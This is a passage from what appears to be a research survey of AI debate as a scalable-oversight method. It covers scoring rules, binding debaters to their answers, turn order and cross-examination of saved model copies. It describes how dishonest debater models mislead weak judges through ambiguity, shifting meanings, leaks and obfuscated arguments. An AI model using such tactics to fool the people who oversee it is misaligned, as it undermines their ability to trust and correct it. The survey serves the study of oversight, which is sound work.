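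An online research plan, *my personal research agenda version 1*, describes a variant of the experiment that divides each image into 36 squares and shows the judge only 4. A proposer names a digit and reveals squares that support it. A critic, who names no digit, reveals squares that lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's choice. With a judge that did not learn during the debates, this setup reached about 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that saw the whole image. A single agent that chose both the digit and all the squares reached about 90%.

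A 2026 reworking of the experiment kept the 36 squares but trained the judge on the debates themselves. The proposer always declared its digit first. The reworking compared three scoring rules for the critic, where p(a) is the judge's final score for the proposer's digit and p(b) its score for the critic's:

- Under the asymmetric rule, the critic names no digit and tries to make p(a) as low as possible.
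- Under the symmetric rule, the critic names a digit before anyone reveals a square. The proposer tries to raise p(a) − p(b), and the critic tries to lower it.
- Under the late-naming rule, the agents compete over the same difference, but the critic names its digit only after the judge has seen all four squares.

The asymmetric rule lets the critic cast doubt on an answer without offering a better one, which can leave the judge with too little confidence in correct answers. The symmetric rule prevents this by making the critic defend an alternative, but it can remove both agents' reason to show useful evidence. Suppose the image is clearly a 7 and the proposer says so. Any other digit would probably lose, so the critic's best choice is also 7. The difference p(a) − p(b) is then zero whatever the judge sees, so neither agent gains by picking informative squares over random ones.

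Letting the critic name its digit late restores the incentive. The critic can still name 7, but it first looks for squares that would put another digit ahead, so the proposer has to choose squares that keep 7 ahead.

The table gives the MNIST results when each agent revealed two squares at once. Some judges saw only the squares, and others also saw the digits the agents had named. Judges that saw the digits have a single column because the judge and the proposer had almost identical accuracy.

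| Scoring rule | Judge correct, digits hidden | Proposer correct, digits hidden | Judge correct, digits shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Symmetric | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Late naming | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Single agent, no critic | 95.8% | not reported | 94.4% |

Under the symmetric rule, a judge that saw only the squares was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than a judge looking at random squares (60.6%). The proposer's answers were still good, so naming digits early had damaged only the evidence. Judges that saw the named digits regained accuracy because they had learned to mostly accept the proposer's claim, while penalising the proposer enough to discourage lies. When the agents took turns, one square at a time, accuracy was lower under nearly every rule, but judges that saw only the squares under the symmetric rule stayed near 58%.

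The results give late naming only limited support. When the digits were hidden, it produced much better evidence than the symmetric rule, but the proposer was right less often. When the digits were shown, the two rules were almost equal. No rule with a critic clearly beat a single agent without one. Late naming also gives the critic the freedom that the undeclared liar had in 2018. This freedom is useful when the proposer is wrong and the critic is looking for the truth, but it is a risk when the proposer is right.

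### Binding language models to their first answers

Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of matching answers by having the critic assess the proposer's solution instead of offering its own. Before either agent made a speech, the critic declared whether it agreed with the solution, and neither agent could switch sides afterwards. When they agreed, the judge still had evidence because it could inspect the solution itself, which was a computer program or a completed logic puzzle.

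Almost all the benefit of these debates came from the critic's opening position, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three model pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. The critic could not change its position in any version of the experiment, so the results do not measure the effect of binding the critic to that position. They do show that a declared position can help the judge even when the later argument makes no measurable difference.

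The strongest evidence against binding models to their first answers comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave two models expert-level questions and concentrated on cases where the models disagreed and at least one was right. In debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In collaborative discussions, the models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and after each exchange either could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative discussions and 49.2% after the debates, about the rate expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

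Binding forces the judge to settle every dispute, even when one of the models could have recognised its own mistake. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Jiang and colleagues derive,

judge's accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining dispute. Binding makes the first term zero, so accuracy is simply q. Suppose q is 50%. If the models agree on the right answer in 40% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 15% and still disagree in 45%, accuracy rises to 62.5%. If the 40% and the 15% are reversed, it falls to 37.5%. Letting models revise their answers therefore helps a weak judge only if they persuade each other of the truth more often than of a mistake.

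Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They also gave the collaborating models a shared goal, so the 12.9-point gain does not measure the effect of revision alone. A debater rewarded only for winning would have no reason to adopt its opponent's answer.

Early declaration is therefore most useful against a dishonest debater with many lies to choose from, and most harmful to sincere agents that could still correct their mistakes. Letting debaters concede but not switch to a third answer could restrict the liar while still allowing corrections. In the collaborative version, a model can already only keep its answer or adopt the other one. In the MNIST game, such a rule would still stop the liar from switching to another false digit. But an honest, mistaken debater would have reason to concede only if conceding earned more than defending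 the mistake and losing.

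## Arguing simultaneously or in turn

Once Alice and Bob have fixed their answers, the rules must still specify whether they argue simultaneously or in turn. In three simultaneous rounds, each debater can reply to two of the other's speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered. If Alice always speaks first and Bob second, he can reply to all three of her speeches, while she can reply to only two of his.

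If Bob wins because he spoke second, his extra reply can harm the integrity of the outcome in the same way a leak would. Several experiments suggest that speaking order affects verdicts, but their results differ on which speaker it helps.

### How software makes turns simultaneous

Software can call two models one after the other and still keep their turns simultaneous, as long as neither sees the other's new statement before writing its own. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) call such a procedure "simultaneous in information" in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They had pairs of language models play ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and in some games each model sent the other a one-sentence message before choosing its move. The software held back the first message while the second model wrote its own, then showed each model the other's message before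 either moved.

The same method works for a round of debate:

1. The software saves a copy of the transcript as it stood at the end of the previous round.
2. It sends this copy to Alice's model and stores her speech in the buffer.
3. It sends the same copy to Bob's model and stores his speech.
4. It adds both speeches to the transcript, which both debaters read in the next round.

The operator can check a round by comparing the two debaters' inputs, which should be identical apart from each debater's own instructions and private notes. Retries need care because if Bob's call fails and the software repeats it after step 4 with the current transcript, he will see Alice's speech before writing his own.

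In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) hid current speeches in this way in all three rounds of their debates, so that neither side would have a first-mover advantage. The method still relies on an honest operator.

### Which speaker judges favour

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 questions of opinion. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in every pairing, with three speeches a side, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Because the questions had no correct answers, the researchers could measure which debater won but not whether the judge was right.

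In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pairing. If speaking order didn't matter, the second debater would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. The researchers show the exact counts only on a chart, but as a reference point, 163 or more wins (56%) would happen by chance only about one time in 50. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In that pairing, o3 won 76% of the debates, which left less room for speaking order to affect the results.

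The way sides were assigned could also explain this result. Before each sequential debate, the first debater chose which side to defend and the second had to take the other. The researchers told the first debater that the judge was a person likely to disagree with what that model believed, and the models often chose the side this person would like. The real judge was a neutral model that, on average, picked the same side in 86% of the debates on a given question. The first debater may therefore often have chosen a side to please the imaginary judge, leaving the second with the side the real judge preferred.

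Having the models take turns to open doesn't solve this problem. If both would choose the same side, the second to speak always gets the other side. The second debater would also defend its own beliefs more often, and the same experiments showed that models are more persuasive when they do, so some of its advantage may come from the choice of sides.

In an earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) measured judges' accuracy instead. They used questions with known answers, from reading comprehension to mathematics, and found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Speaking order could still have decided many verdicts. Suppose the correct side wins 80% of the time when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If it speaks second in half the debates, the judge is right 70% of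 the time overall, the same as in a simultaneous format where the correct side always has a 70% chance of winning.

Human judges, by contrast, seem to favor the side that speaks first. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, the two sides alternated for six speeches. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider, at 75% and 32%, in the debates that the researchers had not rewritten to exploit a bias. The second speaker always had the last word, but this doesn't seem to have helped. The reason may be that the first speaker also introduced the case to judges who had never read the story, and so had the first chance to choose which facts they noticed.

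These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the study used only four stories and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The correct side spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest. Among judges who explained their reasoning, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the correct side spoke first in both of the easiest stories. The statistical test gives a probability of less than one in 1,000 that so large a gap would arise by chance, but it treats hundreds of judgments as independent when they concern only four stories.

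The content of a story could easily matter more than the order of the speeches. In a story about a stolen necklace, the best clue was heel marks in a carpet, and the wrong suspect had coat pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the rest.

Six AI models also judged the four debates that the researchers had not rewritten. They chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts, whereas people reading the same debates chose the first speaker 71% of the time. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish a difference between people and models, but they suggest that an order effect measured with AI judges may not hold for human judges.

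### Conforming to an answer already given

Speaking order can also change what the debaters say. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) asked models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models cooperated to find the correct verdict, and continued until they agreed or had completed four rounds. In the synchronous version, each model gave its verdict without seeing the others' verdicts for that round. In the round-robin version, the models answered in order, and each read the verdicts given before its own.

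In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. But in the round-robin version, where models could see earlier verdicts before giving their own, GPT-4.1 was one of the two models that conformed most to them.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate these two tendencies with a statistical model. Each possible verdict v gets a score, and a higher score makes the model more likely to choose it:

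score(v) = θ + φ + α·s + γ₁·n₁ + γ₂·n₂

Here θ is the model's general tendency to choose the verdict v, and φ is the effect of the particular dispute on that choice. The term s is 1 if the model chose v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The term n₁ is the number of times v came up in earlier rounds, and n₂ is the number of models that have already chosen it in the current round, so γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. When models answer simultaneously, the γ₂ term disappears because no model can see the others' verdicts from the current round. The γ₁ term remains, so models can still conform in later rounds, but only after each has given an independent answer in the first.

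That first answer is valuable because the judge can take disagreement as a sign that a question is difficult. In the synchronous debates, the two models disagreed in the first round 34% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair. If the second model goes along with the first, the judge never sees much of this disagreement and may mistake the models' agreement for two independent opinions.

Conformity is less of a danger when the rules assign each debater a side. Prasad and Nguyen asked models after each speech how likely they were to win. Average confidence rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the final ones, even though the models had read their opponents' earlier arguments. In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% sure of winning. Models told to defend a position seem, if anything, too resistant to opposing arguments. The case for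 hiding first answers is therefore strongest when agents choose their own answers, as in the original form of debate.

### Separating information from the last word

In an ordinary sequential debate, the second speaker knows more when it writes, and the judge also reads its speech last. Either could give it an advantage, and a win rate alone can't show which one does. Having the debaters write simultaneously removes the difference in information, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other, so any advantage from being read last has to be addressed by varying the order in which the speeches appear.

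Some evidence suggests that an answer's position on the page can affect the judge's decision by itself. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges often favoured whichever answer came first or whichever came second, more strongly after debates than in other formats. The standard debates were simultaneous, so neither debater had seen more than the other.

An experiment could measure the two effects separately by keeping the order of presentation fixed and changing only what each debater sees. In a one-round version, Alice and Bob would each write one speech blind on each question, then another after reading the opponent's blind speech. The judge would always read a speech by Alice and then one by Bob, without knowing what either had seen. Each debater would defend the correct answer half the time. The table shows the conditions, with invented results for two equally skilled debaters.

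| Condition | Alice has read | Bob has read | Bob's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blind | Nothing | Nothing | 55% |
| Bob informed | Nothing | Alice's speech | 63% |
| Alice informed | Bob's speech | Nothing | 47% |

In this example, being read last raises Bob's win rate by 5 percentage points, since he wins 55% of the time when neither debater has seen the other's speech. Reading Alice's speech adds another 8 points, and letting Alice read his takes away 8. Someone who ran only an ordinary sequential debate would see only the 63% and couldn't tell how much of Bob's 13-point advantage came from being read last and how much from reading Alice's speech. Only one speech changes between the first row and either of the others, so differences in the quality of the other speech can't skew the comparison.

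The third condition is awkward because Alice would be answering a speech the judge hasn't read yet. Carro and colleagues did not swap the order of speeches in their 2025 sequential debates because the exchanges would have become incoherent. Requiring every reply to first state the claim it answers would largely solve this problem. For example, a judge could understand "Bob relies on Schedule 4, but an amendment deleted it" before or after reading Bob's speech. Prasad and Nguyen already required their debaters to quote an opponent's exact claim before rebutting it.

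The experiment would need about 600 debates in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 63%. The debates should cover hundreds of different questions, so that a few easy ones can't determine the result, as they may have with the four detective stories. All speeches should have the same word limit, and both people and AI models should judge them.

A further condition could let Bob read Alice's speech but forbid him to mention it. He could still adapt his case to it. For instance, if he saw that she had the amendment, he could drop the maintenance story and argue late notice instead. If this raised his win rate as much as an open reply did, most of the benefit of reading her speech would come from tailoring his case. That would be a strong reason to prefer simultaneous turns, because silent tailoring, unlike an open rebuttal, gives the judge nothing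 to check.

### What simultaneous turns cost

The drawback of simultaneous turns is that debaters can't rebut an argument until the next round. If Bob cites Schedule 4 in the first round, Alice can't produce the amendment until the second. If he saves his claim about late notice for his final speech, she can't answer it at all, whereas in a sequential debate she could if she spoke second. A rule against introducing new evidence in the last round reduces this problem. Liu and colleagues imposed this rule on the closing speeches in their debates.

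The experiments so far suggest that the loss is small for many questions. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a small model debated questions about short stories, which the judge knew only through the debaters' quotations. After two rounds of simultaneous debate, the judge was right 77% of the time. The researchers compared this with three formats in which the advocates never saw an opposing argument:

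| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A two-round debate | 77% |
| Both advocates' speeches together | 75% |
| Each advocate's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| One advocate only | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most 2 points, and even that gain may be due to a difference in training, since the advocates in the other formats had trained without an opponent. One-round debates, without replies, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect in 2024 when they cut debates from three rounds to one, which fits Elasky and colleagues' result for later rebuttals.

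Rebuttals may have added so little because the judges failed to use them. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. A better judge would gain more from rebuttals, and so would lose more if the rules delayed them. Short stories and brief puzzles may also be poor tests of rebuttals, since a single speech can contain most of what matters. In the contract debate, Alice needs a chance to reply, because she can't know that the amendment is decisive until Bob relies on Schedule 4.

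Some debates have to be sequential. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training method could hardly attack a solution without reading it first, and the PSPACE result also depends on each debater responding to the previous statement.

A mixed format avoids much of the conflict. The debaters can state their answers and opening arguments simultaneously, when there is nothing yet to rebut and the danger of conforming or tailoring is greatest. They can then take turns replying. The rules still need some way to offset the advantage of speaking last.

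### Playing both orders or adjusting the score

The correction that takes the least extra work is to show the judge the same speeches again with the two sides swapped. It requires one extra verdict and no new arguments, but it works properly only for simultaneous turns, where no speech depends on another from the same round. Carro and colleagues combined simultaneous turns with swapped speeches in their 2026 experiments with human and AI judges.

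Debaters who speak in turn have to repeat the whole debate with the other one opening. Suppose again that Alice, who is right, wins 80% of the time when she speaks second and 60% when she speaks first. If the two verdicts are independent, she wins both debates 48% of the time, each debater wins one 44% of the time, and Bob wins both 8% of the time. A judge who accepts only double wins is right in 48 of every 56 decided cases, or 86%, compared with 70% for a single debate, but leaves 44% of questions undecided. In practice the verdicts would not be independent, because a judge who misunderstands a contract once will probably misunderstand it again. The gain in accuracy would therefore be smaller.

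A split result is itself useful because, like Kovařík and Carey's test, it indicates that the order of speaking may have decided the verdict.

The operator should start both debates from fresh copies of the models, so that the debaters in the second don't remember the first. If Bob has already read Alice's argument about the amendment, he can prepare for it before she speaks, and the attempt to cancel one advantage creates a leak.

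Debaters have to swap sides to correct for one side of a question being easier to defend, because swapping the speaking order doesn't do this. Arnesen and colleagues had each pair of models debate every question twice, once from each side, and gave the win to the model the judge had more confidence in on average. Balancing sides and speaking order takes four verdicts per pair of debaters. Carro and colleagues collected that many for their simultaneous debates in 2025, which came to 24 verdicts per question across six pairings.

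Whether it is worth running debates in both orders depends on the purpose. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders left judges' average accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variation, so they concluded that random order is enough. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure accuracy over thousands of questions. Random order is also a sensible default in training because neither debater benefits from it on average, although it still adds noise to the reward for each debate. When a single important decision depends on the verdict, random order still gives one debater the advantage, and chance decides which one.

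The judge could instead adjust the score, much as the player who moves second in Go receives extra points. Suppose second speakers win 58% of a large set of balanced debates. The natural scale for the correction is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The second speaker's advantage is then ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32. If the judge gives Bob a 60% chance of being right after he speaks second, his log-odds are 0.41. Subtracting 0.32 leaves 0.09, or a probability of about 52%.

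This correction needs only one debate per question, but it also needs a judge whose probabilities are reliable. Arnesen and colleagues had to train their judge because the original model was overconfident. The correction must also go in the right direction. An adjustment based on the AI judges in the 2025 experiment would take points from second speakers, which would make human judges' verdicts worse if people do favour whoever speaks first. Even for one judge, the advantage can differ between pairs of debaters, as it seems to have done for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it can change as debaters learn to exploit their position. A fixed adjustment also takes the same number of points from Bob whether he learned nothing useful from Alice's speech or learned from it which story to abandon.

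## Questioning copies of a debater that cannot communicate

A debater whose story is about to fail can keep the same words and change what they mean, instead of switching to another story. Binding doesn't prevent this, because the statement in the transcript stays the same. Simultaneous turns don't either, because the debater changes the meaning later, in reply to a challenge.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how they ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles before judges who knew little physics. Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an isolated copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim.

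### The ambiguity problem

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore questions or pretend not to understand them. The researchers therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supported its position with a few smaller claims, the opponent objected to one of them, and the next round covered only that objection. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last, narrowest dispute.

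Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater. An argument could have only 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

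In general, the debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. One meaning of X is true but doesn't imply Y, while another implies Y but is false. When there are only two meanings, the opponent can ask which one the debater intends. Often there are many meanings, and separating them would take more text than the judge can read. The judge can't penalise every ambiguous statement, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be ambiguous.

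### Counting primes

In cross-examination, a debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question of up to 200 characters about it. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote the statement, answers within the same limit. The exchange happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees it only if the questioner quotes it. The questioner may ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to quote.

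Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine.

1. The dishonest debater claims that five of its nine primes are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the next round is about this objection.
2. To reach five, the dishonest debater counts three primes up to 5 and adds two "between 5 and 10".
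3. Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to restate "between 5 and 10" using the symbols for "less than" and "greater than".

Either meaning of "between" ruins the argument, but in a different place.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Does it contain two primes? | Do the two groups add up correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than 5, up to 10 | No, only 7 | Yes |
| From 5 up to 10 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, both groups include 5 |

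In the example, the copy chooses the first meaning, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes. If the copy had chosen the other meaning, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. If the dishonest debater later denied what its copy said, the honest debater could quote the contradiction to the judge.

A dishonest debater therefore has to either answer consistently and expose the flaw, or answer inconsistently and risk being quoted. It might also refuse to answer, though Barnes and colleagues hope the judge would hold a quoted refusal against it. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but did not measure its effect on judges' accuracy.

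Letting a questioner choose which answer to quote can also hurt an honest debater. If a copy picks between two meanings by tossing a coin, ten separate questions will produce both meanings in all but one of every 512 attempts, on average. But if an honest debater's copy makes a careless mistake in 5% of its answers, ten questions will produce at least one mistake 40% of the time, and the dishonest debater can quote it. Showing the judge all ten answers would make such mistakes less damaging.

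A question can also leak information to the copy. In the contract debate, if Alice asks a saved copy of Bob whether "planned maintenance" includes work done after the amendment, she reveals that an amendment matters. It would be safer to ask which hours count and which document says so. The software should also use a fresh copy for every question, since a copy that saw all ten could guess from them where the debate was heading.

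### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle in theory from the class PSPACE, which ordinary debate reaches, to the class NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read or for anyone to write down. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

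To see where the extra power comes from, suppose Bob gives the wrong result for a calculation of 2ⁿ steps. In an ordinary debate, he describes the state of the calculation at the beginning, middle and end, and Alice challenges the half that contains a mistake. They divide that half in the same way and continue until a single step is left, which the judge can check. For a calculation of about a million steps, this takes only 20 rounds.

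This works only if Bob can describe each state exactly. If a state is larger than the whole transcript, his description will fit a huge number of states. Some of them follow correctly from the beginning and others lead correctly to the end, even if none does both. Whichever half Alice attacks, Bob can say he meant a state that makes that half correct.

Cross-examination closes this escape as follows:

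1. The software saves a copy of Bob at the start. Alice can ask it for any single bit of the state at any point in the calculation.
2. The copy doesn't know which half Alice has attacked, so its answers can't depend on that. Its most likely answers to all the possible questions form a fixed record, as if Bob had written out the entire calculation in advance.
3. Because Bob's result is wrong, the record contains a wrong step. Alice knows how the copy would answer, so she can steer the debate to that step.
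4. The step involves only a few bits. If Bob gives the bits in the record, the judge can see the mistake. If he changes one, Alice asks the copy about it several times and quotes the answer that contradicts him.

The record can also contain an exponentially long proof that Bob claims to have, so the method reaches NEXP. The judge reads only the disputed step and a few quotations.

### Provers in separate rooms

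Complexity theorists had already found the same increase in power in interactive proofs, where a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power that is trying to convince it that a statement is true. With one prover, the verifier can check any problem in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that with two provers that can't communicate, it can check exactly the problems in NEXP. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two bank robbery suspects who, if innocent, can convince the police more easily by telling matching stories in separate rooms.

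A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. Babai and colleagues attribute the gain in power to removing this freedom, and they describe a simple way to remove it. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the other. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer to each possible question is fixed in advance, like the record in cross-examination. If even one of the first prover's 100 answers differs from this record, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance that the provers have escaped detection every time is about 0.004%.

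If the provers could talk during a check, the second could learn what the first had said and repeat it. Together they would be no more constrained than a single prover, and the guarantee would cover only PSPACE. However, Babai and colleagues show that the provers may talk between checks without harming the result, because the verifier makes a new random choice each time.

Even the timing of messages could carry information between provers. Babai and colleagues point out that a protocol can prevent this by fixing in advance who sends each message and when. In cross-examination, the operator could release every answer after the same delay.

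Isolation doesn't make checks independent if each prover receives many questions at once. Fortnow and colleagues assumed it did in an earlier version of their paper, and withdrew two results when they found the error. This is another reason to use a fresh copy for each question.

Debate can't use these protocols unchanged, because their proofs need a precise mathematical definition of correctness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when checking relies on a black box, such as human judgement. They show that competition between provers can make up for this, because an opponent with an incentive to find the flawed step can point the judge to it. The judge then doesn't need the algebra that the single verifier uses.

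### What private information adds

A player knows less if messages are hidden from it or if it is made to forget them, but these two restrictions don't help a judge equally. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games in which two players with unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", try to convince a referee with limited computing power. The players communicate only through the referee, who can decide what each learns about the other's messages. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later settled the case where the referee hides information but both players remember everything they have seen.

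The table combines the results reported in Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998). They apply when the player with the correct answer must be able to win at least two thirds of the time.

| What the players know and remember | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every message | PSPACE |
| The referee hides messages, and there is one round | PSPACE |
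| The referee hides messages over many rounds, and both players remember all they have seen | EXP |
| The player arguing "yes" forgets earlier rounds, and the other does not | NEXP |
| The player arguing "no" forgets earlier rounds, and the other does not | coNEXP |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The class coNEXP is like NEXP, but with long proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Private information alone therefore expands what the referee can decide from PSPACE to EXP, but only when there are many rounds. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* adds that little was known about games between the extremes of one round and many.

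The further step to NEXP requires a player that forgets. A saved copy of the debater meets this requirement because it has all the debater's abilities but no memory of later rounds. If NEXP is larger than EXP, as theorists expect, just hiding messages from debaters with full memories can't achieve everything that cross-examination can.

The gain from hiding messages also depends on keeping the referee's random choices secret. According to *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, the power of the many-round game drops from EXP to PSPACE if those choices are public. A leak from the judge's random number generator could therefore remove the entire theoretical benefit of private messages.

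These classes describe which questions ideal players could settle, not how often a real judge will be wrong. In the contract debate, for example, a leak can change the verdict even though the question is simple enough for ordinary debate to settle.

### Can copies predict each other?

The proof for NEXP assumes that Alice knows how Bob's copy would answer every question, because the two debaters are copies of the same model. Short debates don't need this assumption. In the prime-number example, the honest debater only has to ask one question and read the answer. But when the record has exponentially many entries, Alice could never find the wrong step by asking about them one at a time.

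One reader of Barnes and colleagues' post doubted that copies would know this much about each other. If two copies of a person had to solve different puzzles as quickly as possible, each would work on its own puzzle and learn little about the other. Debaters might similarly use their computing time on their own arguments. A reply suggested that the two debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights. That would make prediction easier, but it would also expose much of each debater's private reasoning to the other, which some other safeguards try to prevent.

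Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. Bob needs to be unpredictable to Alice but give the same answers as his own saved copy, even though all of them are the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate in secret.

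Suppose each team chooses one policy, and both members follow it with separate random draws. If the policy is always to play rock, the other team can always play paper and win. If the policy is to choose evenly among the three moves, the teammates will match only a third of the time, so a team that always plays the same move will win more often than it loses against them. Every policy has a reply that wins more often than it loses. If the teams draw when both fail to match, at least one team will therefore always want to change its policy. In training, this could make the debaters keep adapting to each other's latest strategy without ever settling on an honest one.

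The conclusion changes if only one player at a time can change its move. When one team plays rock and the other plays paper, neither member of the losing team can improve the result alone, so this is an equilibrium. But finding equilibria in team games is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when members of opposing teams share a goal with their teammates but can't coordinate perfectly. No polynomial-time method is known for PPAD-complete problems.

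A shared secret would solve the problem in rock-paper-scissors. If teammates could see the same hidden random draw, they could play matching moves that the other team couldn't predict, and the usual equilibrium would return. Bob could make the debate more stable in a similar way, by writing a random choice in his private notes before the software saves his copy. But the proof for NEXP requires Alice to predict the copy's answers. She could no longer do that, which would weaken the argument for the game's theoretical power.

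### Trying it with people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for experiments with human debaters. One is backtracking. If Bob's answer about an earlier statement surprises Alice, the debate returns to the round where he made it. He confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. A debater who was losing could keep asking to go back, so the method depends on debaters acting in good faith. It could also take exponentially long if the debaters kept surprising each other.

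The other substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes about what they mean. If Alice thinks Bob has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, she can challenge him:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers Alice's question about it.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and sees both Bob's answer and his partner's, without being told which is which.
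3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and readers of their post soon found problems with it. A random guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should always make a challenge. If the two answers are identical and the debate continues, the challenge has leaked information, because Alice's partner has now read the entire debate and Bob's has read only part of it. A debater who is losing could make a challenge just to bring a partner up to date.

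One proposed fix was to ask only yes-or-no questions and let Alice win if Bob and his partner disagree. Alice's partner would then not need to read the debate. But Alice could ask about something so obscure that even an honest pair would probably disagree, or Bob and his partner could plan to always answer yes. Randomly reversing the wording of the question would make the second trick harder.

*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 report on the continuing experiments, describes a simpler rule. The questioned debater's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers in that debater's place. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean. It also removes the leak to the challenger's partner, although the question itself can still reveal information.

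### Arguments too large to check

Cross-examination forces a debater to settle on one version of its argument, but the opponent still has to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that neither side knew where it went wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

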